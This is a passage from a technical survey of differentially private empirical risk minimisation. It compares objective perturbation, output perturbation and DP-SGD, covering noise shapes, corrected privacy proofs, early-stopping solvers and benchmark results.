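- θ may take any value.

The last condition is essential. If every parameter must be non-negative and the best vector is zero, the constraint removes the negative noise values. The remaining noise no longer cancels in θᵀx, and for an x with equal positive entries it adds up to an error of order σ√d.

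Jain and Thakurta tested the prediction on Cod-RNA, a dataset with about 60,000 records and eight features, by appending increasing numbers of zeros to every feature vector. The accuracy of both Gaussian methods stayed nearly constant, while that of both gamma methods fell sharply. The extra coordinates cannot affect the model's predictions, but they make the gamma noise larger in the original eight. The privacy setting was very weak, however, with ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻³. This δ is 42 times 1/n, where n = 42,000 is the number of training records.

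The dimension-free rate is an improvement only when there are more features than records. At d = 100 and n = 10,000, √d/n is 0.001 and 1/√n is 0.01, so the ordinary √d bound is the better of the two. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, found a bound that is at least as good as both, up to constants and logarithms. They replaced d with the rank of the feature matrix, the number of linearly independent directions in which the records vary. Their excess risk on the training data is at most

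‖θ*‖ √(1 + 2·rank·log(1/δ))/(nε),

for a convex generalised linear loss with slope at most 1 and no constraint on θ, where θ* is now the best vector for the training data. The rank can never exceed n or d. One of Jain and Thakurta's other datasets, of web addresses, has about 20 million features and 70,000 training records. Its rank is at most 70,000, so replacing d with the rank reduces the bound by a factor of at least 17.

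The proof concerns gradient descent with Gaussian noise at every step, not output or objective perturbation. For a generalised linear loss, every gradient is a weighted sum of feature vectors, so it lies in the subspace they span. Only the part of the noise inside this subspace can change training predictions, and its expected squared length is σ² times the rank, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. The proof uses n²ε² steps over the whole dataset, or 25 million in the running example, so it does not directly describe a practical training run.

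Song and colleagues also proved that the dependence on rank is unavoidable. Earlier lower bounds used a linear loss, which has no minimum unless θ is constrained. Song and colleagues instead used the absolute error |θᵀx − y|, with feature vectors that are either zero or have a single entry of 1. Fitting such data means estimating many separate averages, so the fingerprinting argument applies again. For these models, the error added by privacy therefore depends on how many directions the data occupy, rather than on the dimension itself.

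### Fitting the noise to the shape of the possible changes

Under pure differential privacy, a different saving comes from the shape of the noise. Gamma noise treats all directions alike, which is wasteful if one record can move the protected vector further in some directions than in others. K-norm noise, which Hardt and Talwar introduced in 2010, has density proportional to

exp(−ε‖b‖_K/Δ_K),

where ‖·‖_K is any norm and Δ_K is the largest change that one record can cause, measured in that norm. The privacy proof is the same triangle inequality as before. The Euclidean norm gives gamma noise, and the sum of absolute values gives independent Laplace noise. A third choice, the largest absolute coordinate, gives noise whose contours are cubes.

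Awan and Slavković (2018) show in *Structure and Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* that the best norm has as its unit ball the convex hull of all the changes one record can cause. This hull is the smallest convex set containing those changes. Any other norm needs a larger ball to cover them, and so adds noise in directions where no record could have had that much effect. In a two-dimensional example, where the statistics are the sum of a bounded variable and twice the sum of its squares, the hull has an area of 13.3, compared with 16.2 for the smallest circle around it and 19.5 for the diamond for Laplace noise.

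The hull gives the most concentrated noise and the lowest entropy of any K-norm mechanism. It does not minimise every measure of error, as a counterexample from Awan and Slavković shows. Noise with an arbitrary hull can also be slow to sample. Noise with a cube is easy to sample by drawing a radius from a gamma distribution with shape d + 1, then a point uniformly from the cube of that radius.

The benefit for ERM depends on how the features are bounded. If the only limit is ‖x‖ ≤ 1, rotating the data gives another allowed dataset, so the hull of the possible changes is a Euclidean ball. Gamma noise already has the best shape in that case, for both output and objective perturbation.

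If each feature lies between −1 and 1 instead, one record can change the summed gradient of logistic regression by up to 2 in every coordinate, and the possible changes nearly fill a cube. The Euclidean sensitivity is then 2√d. In high dimension, the Euclidean length of cube-shaped noise is about 0.58 times that of gamma noise, and the length of independent Laplace noise is 1.41 times that of gamma noise. All three lengths grow as d^1.5. The choice of norm can change only the constant, because the K-norm of the noise always has mean dΔ_K/ε.

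Awan and Slavković extended objective perturbation to any norm and simulated logistic regression with seven features. They used either 10,000 or 100,000 records (their text and a caption disagree) and measured the distance from the true parameters. Cube-shaped noise reached an error of about 1 at ε = 1/16, while Laplace noise needed ε = 1/8. Gamma noise fell between them. They also varied the share of ε that pays for the noise, with the rest covering one record's effect on the curvature. Raising this share from 50% to 85% improved accuracy further, but they did not choose it privately. (Their printed formula for the extra penalty has a sign error, since its exponent should be ε times one minus this share.)

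Cube-shaped noise also helps when the largest error in any coordinate matters. For d averages of yes-or-no attributes, Steinke and Ullman proved that it keeps every error below α with n = 4d/(εα) records, whereas independent Laplace noise needs an extra factor of log d. When each coordinate of the features is bounded separately, cube-shaped noise is also shorter than gamma noise, so Gaussian noise becomes preferable only at a higher dimension. For a vector with these sensitivities, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and with the smallest valid σ, Gaussian noise is shorter than cube-shaped noise only above about 35 dimensions, but shorter than gamma noise above 12.

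## Objective perturbation with Gaussian noise: privacy proofs and approximate minimisers

In high dimension, Gaussian noise shifts the gradient less than gamma noise does, but it needs a different privacy proof. For gamma noise, bounding the distance between the two noise vectors that could have produced the same output is enough. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the densities also depends on how far the noise extends along the line joining those vectors. Kifer and colleagues gave the first proof in 2012. Their noise scale is correct for logistic regression and other generalised linear losses, but one step of the proof is wrong. Redberg and colleagues later repaired that step and showed that much less noise is enough.

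### The 2012 algorithm

Kifer and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours when one contains exactly one record more than the other. Let L be the largest possible length of one record's gradient and c the largest possible eigenvalue of one record's Hessian. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Add a quadratic penalty, if necessary, so that nΛ is at least 2c/ε.
2. Draw b with independent normal coordinates of variance σ² = L²(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε².
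3. Publish the θ that minimises the regularised risk plus bᵀθ/n.

For pure differential privacy, step 2 draws gamma noise with β = ε/(2L) instead.

Both formulas come from splitting ε in half. One half covers the determinants. An extra record multiplies the determinant of the Hessian by at most 1 + c/(nΛ), and step 1 keeps this below e^(ε/2). The other half covers the noise densities. Let g be the gradient of the extra record's loss at the published θ. The two noise vectors that lead to this θ differ by g, so the logarithm of their density ratio is at most

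(2|bᵀg| + ‖g‖²)/(2σ²).

The formula for σ keeps this below ε/2 as long as |bᵀg| is at most Lσ√(2 log(2/δ)). If g were a fixed vector, bᵀg would be normal with a standard deviation of at most Lσ. The probability of |bᵀg| exceeding the limit would then be below δ, which approximate differential privacy allows.

In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵), L is 1 and c is 1/4. The penalty gives nΛ = 100, far above the required minimum of 1, and σ is about 20.

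### The excess-risk bound

The gradient of the regularised risk J at the published θ is −b/n. Since J has curvature of at least Λ in every direction, a point whose gradient has length ‖b‖/n lies at most ‖b‖²/(2n²Λ) above the minimum. Adding the cost of the penalty gives a bound on the excess risk on the training data, compared with any reference vector θ₀:

‖b‖²/(2n²Λ) + (Λ/2)‖θ₀‖².

Kifer and colleagues proved this with a noise term four times as large, and Redberg and colleagues gave the sharper version. The expected value of ‖b‖² is dσ², so the best Λ is σ√d/(n‖θ₀‖), and the expected excess risk is then at most

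σ√d‖θ₀‖/n, which is of order L‖θ₀‖√(d log(1/δ))/(nε).

Choosing the best Λ requires knowing ‖θ₀‖, so in practice Λ has to come from a public upper limit on that length.

Kifer and colleagues also proved a better bound for data that curve the objective. They assume that n is at least d² and that, near the minimiser, the summed loss has curvature of order cn/d in every direction, as it would if the records spread their curvature evenly. Under these assumptions, the smallest permitted penalty is enough. Their example is linear regression with feature vectors and parameters of length up to √d, so a single gradient can have length up to about d^1.5. Ignoring logarithms and the privacy parameters, the bound on the excess training risk is d³/n with gamma noise and d^2.5/n with Gaussian noise. The curvature assumption lowers the Gaussian bound to d²/n. This agrees with the earlier quadratic calculation,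 in which minimisation divides the noise by the data's curvature.

### Constraints and unbounded gradients

The limit theorem that extends the privacy guarantee to penalties with kinks also covers constraints on θ. Kifer and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty of i times the distance from θ to the allowed set, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once i is large enough, the penalised problem has exactly the same minimiser as the constrained one.

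In linear regression, the gradient of the squared loss grows without limit as θ grows, but restricting θ to a bounded set limits the gradient there. The penalised problems in the proof have no constraint, however, so the limits on gradient and curvature must also hold outside the set. For a generalised linear loss, we can ensure this by extending the loss as a straight line beyond the values that θᵀx can take inside the set. This leaves the constrained problem unchanged.

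Redberg and colleagues avoid the constraint with a similar straight-line continuation. They choose a threshold C and replace the loss with a straight line wherever its gradient would be longer than C. The clipped loss is still convex, still depends on θ only through θᵀx, and has the same curvature limit c. Its second derivative jumps where the line begins, but this is harmless for the same reason as in the Huber loss. Clipping changes the model, because badly fitted records have less influence than under the squared loss.

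### The wrong step in the 2012 proof

The proof treats g as a fixed vector, stating that it "is independent of the noise vector". This is false, because g is a gradient at the published θ, which depends on b. If g could align with b, |bᵀg| could be as large as L‖b‖, or about Lσ√d. The 2012 noise scale allows for a value of about 4.9Lσ in the running example, while Lσ√d is 10Lσ at d = 100 and 100Lσ at d = 10,000.

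A generalised linear loss rules this out. Its gradient is a number times the feature vector x, and x does not depend on the noise. Only the number does, and its size is limited, so

|bᵀg| ≤ L|bᵀx|, when x has length 1.

Since x is fixed, bᵀx is normal with standard deviation σ. The number multiplying bᵀx may depend on b, but replacing it with its largest possible value removes that dependence. The probability that |bᵀg| exceeds the 2012 limit is therefore below δ, and the 2012 formula for σ still holds. Kifer and colleagues had assumed that each record's Hessian has rank at most one, but they used this assumption only for the determinants.

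There is a related trap in the same step. A given output θ corresponds to one noise vector under D and another under D′, and only the vector for the true dataset follows the Gaussian distribution. Write b and b′ for these vectors, with D′ containing the extra record, so that b′ = b − g. The noise part of the privacy loss is then

(‖g‖² − 2bᵀg)/(2σ²) if the data is D, and
(‖g‖² + 2b′ᵀg)/(2σ²) if the data is D′.

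Each line uses the vector that the algorithm drew, so the same bound on |bᵀx| or |b′ᵀx| applies in both directions. Redberg and colleagues say that the reverse direction works out identically, which is right once one expands the square around b′.

(The 2012 proof also adds δ to a probability density, where it should add δ to the probability of a set of outputs. Integrating the density bound over the set fixes this.)

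Redberg and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues separately found the false independence claim in 2023. They also point out that Iyengar and colleagues' 2019 paper repeats the claim, even though, as far as they know, that paper was the first to state the restriction to generalised linear losses.

For other smooth convex losses, Redberg and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the dimension d, because the determinant term becomes d times as large and ‖b‖ replaces |bᵀx|. But they bound the two terms separately and do not show that any loss needs that much noise.

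The noise and curvature terms can almost cancel. Suppose that every feature vector in D is zero and that D′ adds a record whose loss is the length of θ, smoothed near zero. The gradient of this loss always lies along the noise, which is the worst case for the noise term. With d = 100 and σ = 7.4, that term is typically about 1.35, but the extra record also adds curvature in 99 directions, which contributes about −1.33. The privacy loss is small because the record shortens nΛθ by only 1, while the random length of b has a standard deviation of about 5.

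### Rényi differential privacy

Redberg and colleagues state one of their two new guarantees in terms of Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017. Let Z be the privacy loss when the data is D. For an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence between the output distributions under D and D′ is

(1/(α − 1)) · log E[e^((α−1)Z)],

where E is the average over the algorithm's random choices. An algorithm satisfies (α, r)-Rényi differential privacy if this is at most r for every pair of neighbours. When α is close to 1, the formula gives nearly the average privacy loss. As α grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters.

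The guarantees of separate releases add up at each α, which makes the definition convenient for algorithms with several noisy steps. A guarantee of r at order α implies (ε, δ)-DP with

ε = r + log(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and one can choose the α that gives the smallest ε. Adding Gaussian noise to a vector with sensitivity S gives r = αS²/(2σ²).

### Splitting the privacy loss into two parts

As in the 2011 proof, the output density at θ is the density of the corresponding noise vector times the determinant of the Hessian. The privacy loss is therefore the sum of a determinant part and a noise part. A generalised linear loss simplifies both. One record adds curvature in only one direction, which keeps d out of the determinant part, and its gradient lies along a fixed line, which keeps d out of the noise part. The result is

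|Z| ≤ log(1 + c/(nΛ)) + L²/(2σ²) + |X|,

where X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation L/σ.

Redberg and colleagues originally used −log(1 − c/(nΛ)) as the determinant term, which requires nΛ to be above c. Dwork and colleagues replaced it with the smaller term above, which is finite for any positive Λ. The original is larger because it compares the Hessians from the side of the larger dataset but ignores the curvature that the extra record adds to that dataset's Hessian. With c = 1/4, the difference is negligible at nΛ = 100. At nΛ = 1, the original term is 0.29 and the replacement is 0.22. At nΛ = 1/4, the original is infinite and the replacement is 0.69.

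Inserting the bound on |Z| into the Rényi formula and working out the average gives

r = log(1 + c/(nΛ)) + αL²/(2σ²) + log(2Φ((α − 1)L/σ))/(α − 1),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The middle term is exactly the guarantee for adding Gaussian noise to a vector with sensitivity L. Objective perturbation therefore costs only two small terms more. The last one is at most log 2/(α − 1), and it arises because the proof uses |X| in place of X.

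For logistic loss, part of that last term is avoidable. The slope of the loss always has the same sign, so the noise can raise the privacy loss only when bᵀx has the same sign as the label. Therefore, max(X, 0) can replace |X| when one dataset has an extra record. For any generalised linear loss, Redberg and colleagues instead compare the gradient at the published θ with the gradient at the minimiser without noise, which does not depend on b. This leaves an error term that grows with ‖b‖² in at most two directions and stays finite only for α below a limit proportional to nΛ/c. The bound is tighter in some settings and looser in others.

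The second new guarantee gives δ directly. It inserts the bound on |Z| into the exact condition for (ε, δ)-DP, that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) is at most δ. Let ε̃ = ε − log(1 + c/(nΛ)) be the budget left after the determinant part. If ε̃ is at least L²/(2σ²), as it is in ordinary use, the guarantee holds with

δ = 2[Φ(L/(2σ) − ε̃σ/L) − e^ε̃ · Φ(−L/(2σ) − ε̃σ/L)].

This is twice the value in Balle and Wang's exact formula for Gaussian noise, with sensitivity L and privacy parameter ε̃. (The main text of Redberg and colleagues' paper gives the determinant correction the wrong sign, which would make δ too small. The proof in the appendix has the right sign.)

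### How much noise the new analysis saves

The table gives the σ that each analysis requires in the running example. Kifer, Redberg and Dwork and their colleagues all assume that neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, so the third column converts their results to replacing a record. Repeating the steps of the 2012 proof with two differing records doubles σ. For the new analysis, the column uses the bound of Watkins and Arora, who assume replacement.

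| Analysis | σ, adding or removing | σ, replacing | Mean length of b, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 proof | 20.0 | 39.9 | 398 |
| New analysis | 7.4 | 14.8 | 148 |
| Lower limit | 7.0 | 14.1 | 140 |

The new analysis reduces the required σ by a factor of 2.7 and the expected squared length of the noise by a factor of about seven. With σ = 20, the 2012 proof guarantees ε = 0.5, while the new analysis shows that the same algorithm satisfies the definition with ε of about 0.17.

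Most of the reduction in σ comes from splitting the privacy budget differently. The 2012 proof reserves 0.25 of the budget for the determinants, but at nΛ = 100 they use only 0.0025. Giving the unused part to the noise would halve σ to about 10. Using exact normal probabilities and the exact definition of privacy further lowers it to 7.4.

The last row comes from a lower bound that Redberg and colleagues proved using a linear loss. With this loss, the minimiser is −(v + b)/(nΛ), where v is the sum of the records' gradients, so objective perturbation just adds Gaussian noise to a vector. Any general analysis must require at least as much noise as this special case, and the new analysis is within about 5% of that amount.

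In the running example, gamma noise has a mean length of 404 under the 2011 analysis. The 2012 Gaussian noise is only slightly shorter, so at d = 100 it weakened the privacy guarantee for almost no gain in accuracy. Gaussian noise is clearly better at this dimension only under the new analysis. For a reference model of length 10, the bound σ√d‖θ₀‖/n on the excess training risk is about 0.40 with the 2012 noise and 0.15 with the new noise, each at its best Λ.

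The Rényi guarantee is looser for a single (ε, δ) pair. With σ = 7.4 and neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record, the simple conversion gives ε ≈ 0.68 instead of 0.5. Redberg and colleagues use more precise conversions in their experiments. They also construct a pair of one-dimensional distributions with the same privacy loss as their bound, so numerical software can combine several releases without using the Rényi definition.

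### When the solver stops early

Like the 2011 proof, these proofs assume that the solver returns the exact minimiser. If it stops early, the map from noise to output changes, and a small tolerance does not by itself restore the guarantee. Many points satisfy any given tolerance, and the stopping rule does not prevent the choice among them from depending on the private records. For example, a solver could be designed to encode someone's label in the last decimal place of θ and still meet the tolerance. Ordinary solvers are not designed to do this, but the low-order digits of their output also depend on the data.

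Watkins and Arora give a more natural example, using a linear loss and gradient descent that stops after a fixed number of steps, N. The output is a weighted average of the starting point and the minimiser. If the starting point is a positive multiple of the noise vector, the noise appears in the two terms with opposite signs, and for a suitable step size it cancels exactly. The algorithm then publishes a deterministic function of the data, which satisfies no useful privacy guarantee. A fixed public starting point avoids this.

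### Approximate Minima Perturbation

Iyengar and colleagues dealt with the problem in 2019 by adding a little more noise at the end. Their method, Approximate Minima Perturbation, works as follows:

1. Split ε and δ into a large share for the noise in the objective and a small share for the noise in the output.
2. Draw b and form the perturbed objective, as in objective perturbation.
3. Run any solver until the gradient of that objective has length at most γ.
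4. Add Gaussian noise to the solver's output, scaled to a sensitivity of 2γ/Λ, and publish the result.

Because the objective is strongly convex, the solver's output is within γ/Λ of the exact minimiser. The noise in step 4 therefore only has to mask this small numerical error, rather than a record's whole effect on the minimiser, which is what the noise in output perturbation must mask.

Redberg and colleagues replaced the original privacy proof because it contains the false independence claim. They treat the algorithm as if it released both the exact perturbed minimiser θ* and a noisy version of the difference between the solver's output and θ*. Their analysis of objective perturbation covers the first release.

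For the difference, suppose that an observer already knows θ*. Each dataset then determines the b that must have produced θ*, and so determines the perturbed objective and the solver's output. (If the solver is random, the argument applies to each fixed sequence of its random choices.) The two datasets imply different noise vectors and different solver runs, but both differences have length at most γ/Λ, so they are at most 2γ/Λ apart. Ordinary Gaussian noise protects a vector with that sensitivity. The published model is the sum of the two imagined releases, so it reveals no more than they do together. In the Rényi definition, step 4 adds

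2αγ²/(Λ²σ_out²)

to the value of r for objective perturbation, where σ_out is the standard deviation of the output noise in each coordinate.

The tolerance γ has to be well below 1/n. At γ = 1/n, the sensitivity 2γ/Λ equals 2/(nΛ), the sensitivity of output perturbation, so the noise in the objective would add error without any benefit. At γ = 1/n², which Iyengar and colleagues reached on all their datasets, the sensitivity in the running example is 0.000002. Allocating ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ to the output noise then gives σ_out ≈ 0.001 under the classic formula. The output noise changes a person's score by about 0.001, and the noise in the objective grows by only about 2% because less of the privacy budget is left for it.

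The accuracy theorem agrees. As Watkins and Arora restate it for generalised linear losses, the excess training risk has the usual term of order L‖θ₀‖√(d log(1/δ))/(nε), plus a term of order

‖θ₀‖√(Lγ√(d log(1/δ))/ε),

where θ₀ now minimises the loss without a penalty. With γ of order 1/n², the second term also falls as 1/n and has a weaker dependence on d and ε. (Redberg and colleagues' own worked choice of parameters ends with a factor of d instead of √d, because it puts an unnecessary √d into σ. With the σ that their privacy theorem permits, their risk bound gives √d.)

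The privacy guarantee does not depend on which solver produced the output, as long as the solver reached the tolerance. Users can therefore try several solvers or step sizes on the same perturbed objective without adding to the privacy loss, if they publish only one result, with one draw of output noise. However, the guarantee does not cover publishing the number of steps the solver took, which depends on the private records.

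### What the computation costs

Plain gradient descent needs a number of passes proportional to c/Λ times a logarithm that depends on the tolerance. This is manageable in the running example, where c/Λ is 25, but becomes an obstacle for large datasets with weak penalties. If nΛ stays fixed as n grows, the number of passes grows with n, and the total number of single-record gradients grows as n² log n. Accelerated gradient descent reduces this to n^1.5 log n.

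Redberg and colleagues instead use the stochastic average gradient method. Because the objective is a sum over records, the method can store the latest gradient of every record and update one at a time. They prove that it reaches the required tolerance with high probability after about n log n single-record gradients, as long as nΛ is at least c. The noisy gradient method of Bassily and colleagues needs about n² steps to achieve the best possible order of error. Watkins and Arora note that Bassily, Feldman and others had already reached n log n in 2019 for the population risk of smooth generalised linear losses. The 2019 method also solves a perturbed objective approximately and then adds noise to the output.

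### Stopping early without a second noise

Watkins and Arora showed in 2026 that the output noise is unnecessary if the solver is plain gradient descent. Their algorithm draws b once, starts from zero, takes a fixed number N of full-dataset steps and publishes the result. The proof replaces the map from noise to minimiser with the map from noise to the Nth iterate.

For a quadratic objective with Hessian H, writing z = b/n for the gradient shift and η for the step size, the derivative of that iterate with respect to z is

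−H⁻¹(I − (I − ηH)^N).

When the Hessian is constant, the derivative of the map from noise to output has only negative eigenvalues, so two different noise vectors can never lead to the same output. For logistic regression, the Hessian changes along the path, but the steps shrink geometrically, so the derivative approaches the one that a constant Hessian would give. After enough steps, the symmetric part of the derivative has only negative eigenvalues, which again makes the map one-to-one. The argument works only for noise vectors within a large ball, and the small probability of drawing b outside it counts towards δ.

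Once the map from noise to output is one-to-one, the ratio of output densities splits as usual into a ratio of noise densities and a ratio of Jacobian determinants. The noise recovered from the output is slightly wrong, but the error shrinks geometrically with N, and the privacy guarantee approaches that of the exact minimiser.

Watkins and Arora work through an example with a million records, 10,000 features and Λ = 0.01. Their main theorem requires 1,319 passes over the data for (1, 10⁻⁷)-DP, and a more detailed version of the bound requires 519. For the running example with σ = 14.8, the main theorem requires about 1,080 passes. The proof needs these passes, but gradient descent may reach an accurate solution much sooner.

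The result covers a narrower class of algorithms than Approximate Minima Perturbation does. The loss's second derivative must change at a limited rate, which holds for logistic loss but not for the Huber loss. The solver must use the whole dataset at every step and a fixed step size, which excludes the faster methods that let Approximate Minima Perturbation run with little compute on large datasets. When Λ falls as 1/√n, the solver must compute about n^1.5 log n single-record gradients for the proof to apply.

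## Later comparisons of the two methods, and with noisy gradient descent

In objective perturbation, one random vector shifts the gradient in the same way from the first step of training to the last. DP-SGD, the main rival, draws new noise at every step:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss at the current θ, and shorten any gradient that exceeds a chosen length (clipping).
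3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise to the sum, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published an early version of DP-SGD in 2013, and *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) added error bounds for convex models. The privacy proof covers every intermediate model, so training can stop at any step, and it does not require the loss to be convex. This makes DP-SGD the usual choice for neural networks. However, privacy loss builds up with every step, although drawing random batches slows this.

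### One noise vector or many

A simplified version of DP-SGD that uses all the records at every step is easy to compare with objective perturbation. For the same total privacy loss, T noisy steps need √T times as much noise per step as a single release. The separate noise draws partly cancel, so the final error need not be larger than with a single release.

How much they cancel depends on u = ηhT, where η is the step size and h is the curvature along the given direction. When the steps are small, a fraction e^(−u) of the distance from the starting point to the minimiser remains at the end. The variance of the final error is u(1 − e^(−2u))/2 times that of objective perturbation, ignoring the small part of the privacy budget that objective perturbation uses for determinants. At u = 2 the variances are almost equal, and 13% of the starting distance remains. At u = 5 almost none of the distance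 remains, but the variance is 2.5 times as large.

With a well-chosen step size, the two methods should therefore perform similarly, but a poor choice can add a lot of error. In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵), h is 0.0125 if the data's curvature is spread evenly, and 100 steps reach u = 2 with a step size of 1.6. A step size ten times smaller leaves 82% of the starting distance, and one ten times larger makes the variance about eleven times as large. The best step size depends on the curvature, and therefore on the private records. Much of the disagreement between the published comparisons may come from how they chose the step size.

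### The 2019 benchmark

Iyengar and colleagues ran the first comparison to include current versions of output perturbation, objective perturbation and noisy SGD. They trained logistic regression and a support vector machine with the Huber loss on 13 datasets with up to 47,236 features. Nine of the datasets were public and four came from the ride-hailing company Uber. The broadest earlier test, by Wu and colleagues, had used six datasets with at most 75 features.

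They tested six algorithms:

- Approximate Minima Perturbation, their version of objective perturbation for inexact solvers
- a variant of it that sets every parameter without looking at the data
- noisy gradient descent on small batches
- the two versions of Wu and colleagues' output perturbation, with and without a penalty
- private Frank–Wolfe, which changes the model along one coordinate at a time and so suits models with few nonzero parameters

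Approximate Minima Perturbation was generally the most accurate method, though Frank–Wolfe did best on some high-dimensional datasets suited to a sparse model. The variant of Approximate Minima Perturbation without tuning was nearly as accurate as the tuned version, even though the tuning may have used the private records without counting that use against the privacy budget.

On the four Uber datasets, the best private model was within four percentage points of the non-private one even under very strict privacy. Under more ordinary privacy settings, it was within two points on two of the datasets, equal on the third and slightly better on the fourth. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that the noise may have acted as regularisation on the fourth dataset. These results show what large companies can expect, since the accuracy lost to privacy shrinks as the number of records grows.

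The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the privacy analysis of objective perturbation has since improved. In the running example, the 2019 formula requires a noise level σ of at least 23 for the random linear term, while the later analysis requires 14.8. Objective perturbation therefore won with more noise than it needed. Privacy accounting for DP-SGD has also improved since the first versions, so rerunning the benchmark today would change the results for both methods.

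However, Redberg and colleagues cite *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* and a 2021 guide by McKenna, Paskov and Talwar as evidence that DP-SGD is often more accurate in practice.

### Counting the privacy cost of tuning

Redberg and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on who pays for tuning. They compared three ways of training logistic regression:

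- **DP-SGD with free tuning.** They tried ten learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹ and kept the best, without counting the privacy cost of the search.
- **DP-SGD with paid tuning.** They trained a random number of models, about 15 on average, each with a random learning rate from the same range, and kept the best. The stated ε covers the whole search, using a 2022 analysis by Papernot and Steinke that is tighter than adding up the privacy losses of all the runs.
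- **Objective perturbation.** They used Approximate Minima Perturbation with their new privacy analysis. Its solver also has a learning rate, but trying several values costs no privacy.

Both versions of DP-SGD used the Adam optimiser, an average batch size of 256 and 60 passes over the data. δ was 10⁻⁵, ε ranged from 0.025 to 8, and each result is an average over ten trials. The table gives the test accuracy on Adult, the census dataset from the 2011 experiments, and on Synthetic-L, an artificial dataset with few features:

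| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, free tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, paid tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |

In every row, objective perturbation's accuracy fell between that of DP-SGD with tuning counted against the privacy budget and that of DP-SGD with tuning left out. On Adult at ε = 0.1, counting the tuning lowered DP-SGD's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while DP-SGD without it counted beat objective perturbation by only 0.24 points. At ε = 8 the choice of method hardly mattered. Redberg and colleagues also tested two higher-dimensional datasets, Gisette and Synthetic-H, and report that, overall, objective perturbation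 was consistently competitive with DP-SGD when tuning was counted, and often beat it.

Objective perturbation also has parameters that affect privacy, and Redberg and colleagues set them by a fixed rule. They used the smallest penalty that kept the noise to at most 1.3 times the plain Gaussian noise needed for the same guarantee. In the running example, with neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record, this rule gives Λ of about 0.0002, far below 0.01. The rule depends only on public quantities, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

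This somewhat favours objective perturbation, which used a sensible default, while the learning rate for DP-SGD was searched over seven orders of magnitude. Adam typically moves each parameter by no more than the learning rate at each step. On Adult, 60 passes are roughly 10,000 steps, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ no parameter would move by much more than 0.0001. About half of the range is too small to train a useful model. A narrower range, or a fixed learning rate chosen on public data, would probably have closed much of the gap at ε = 0.1.

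Redberg and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They used Rényi accounting for both methods because the best tools for private tuning required it, although tighter accounting is available for DP-SGD. They also tuned only the learning rate. Tuning the batch size and the number of passes as well could help DP-SGD when tuning doesn't count against the privacy budget, but would probably hurt it when tuning does count.

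Objective perturbation was also at a small disadvantage, because its final output noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 per parameter on every dataset. With an intercept included, each feature vector had length √2, so this noise alone changed each person's score by about 0.2.

### Output perturbation in phases

Output perturbation did poorly in the 2011 experiments and has weaker error bounds than objective perturbation. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the weakness of the bounds comes from adding all the noise in one round. Their method runs output perturbation repeatedly on separate portions of the data. Phase i works as follows:

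1. Take n/2ⁱ records that no earlier phase has used: half of the dataset in the first phase, a quarter in the second, and so on.
2. Minimise the average loss on these records plus (Λᵢ/2)‖θ − θᵢ₋₁‖², where θᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous phase. Λᵢ is eight times as large as in the previous phase.
3. Add Gaussian noise scaled to the sensitivity of this minimiser, and call the result θᵢ.

Each record belongs to only one phase, and later phases depend on it only through a private output. The whole procedure therefore has the same privacy guarantee as a single phase.

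The sensitivity of the minimiser is inversely proportional to the product of the number of records and Λᵢ. In each new phase, the number of records halves and Λᵢ grows eightfold, so the sensitivity and the noise both fall to a quarter of their previous values. After about log₂ n phases, the noise is negligible.

Such a strong penalty would normally ruin the model by holding it close to an arbitrary point. Here it holds the model close to the previous output, which is already a good solution plus some noise. Compared with the previous phase's minimiser before noise, the penalty adds at most

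(Λᵢ/2) · ‖noise of the previous phase‖².

The squared noise length falls by a factor of 16 per phase while Λᵢ grows by a factor of 8, so this error halves each time. The error from the limited sample falls to a quarter each time. The total error over all phases is therefore of the same order as the error from the first.

The resulting excess risk on the population is of order

LD · (1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε)),

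where L is the maximum slope of the loss and D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameter vector. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) had already established this rate, and no private algorithm can improve on it for convex losses in general. The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The second is smaller whenever n exceeds about d log(1/δ)/ε², so with enough data privacy does not change the rate at all. One round of output perturbation has a privacy error of order LD · (√(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(1/2) if the loss has kinks, and with a smooth loss the exponent improves only to 2/3.

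Feldman and colleagues also give a faster version that replaces the minimisation with one pass of SGD and computes only about n single-record gradients in total. It needs a loss whose curvature is at most of order √n, which logistic loss easily satisfies. The version with exact or nearly exact minimisation also handles the hinge loss without smoothing, but it computes about n² gradients.

An optimal rate does not guarantee an accurate model on a dataset of ordinary size. The theorem for the SGD version has a constant of 10, so with D = 10 its bound in the running example is about 2.4, while a model with all parameters at zero has a loss of only 0.69. (The proof also drops a factor of four from the noise, so the constant it supports is larger still.)

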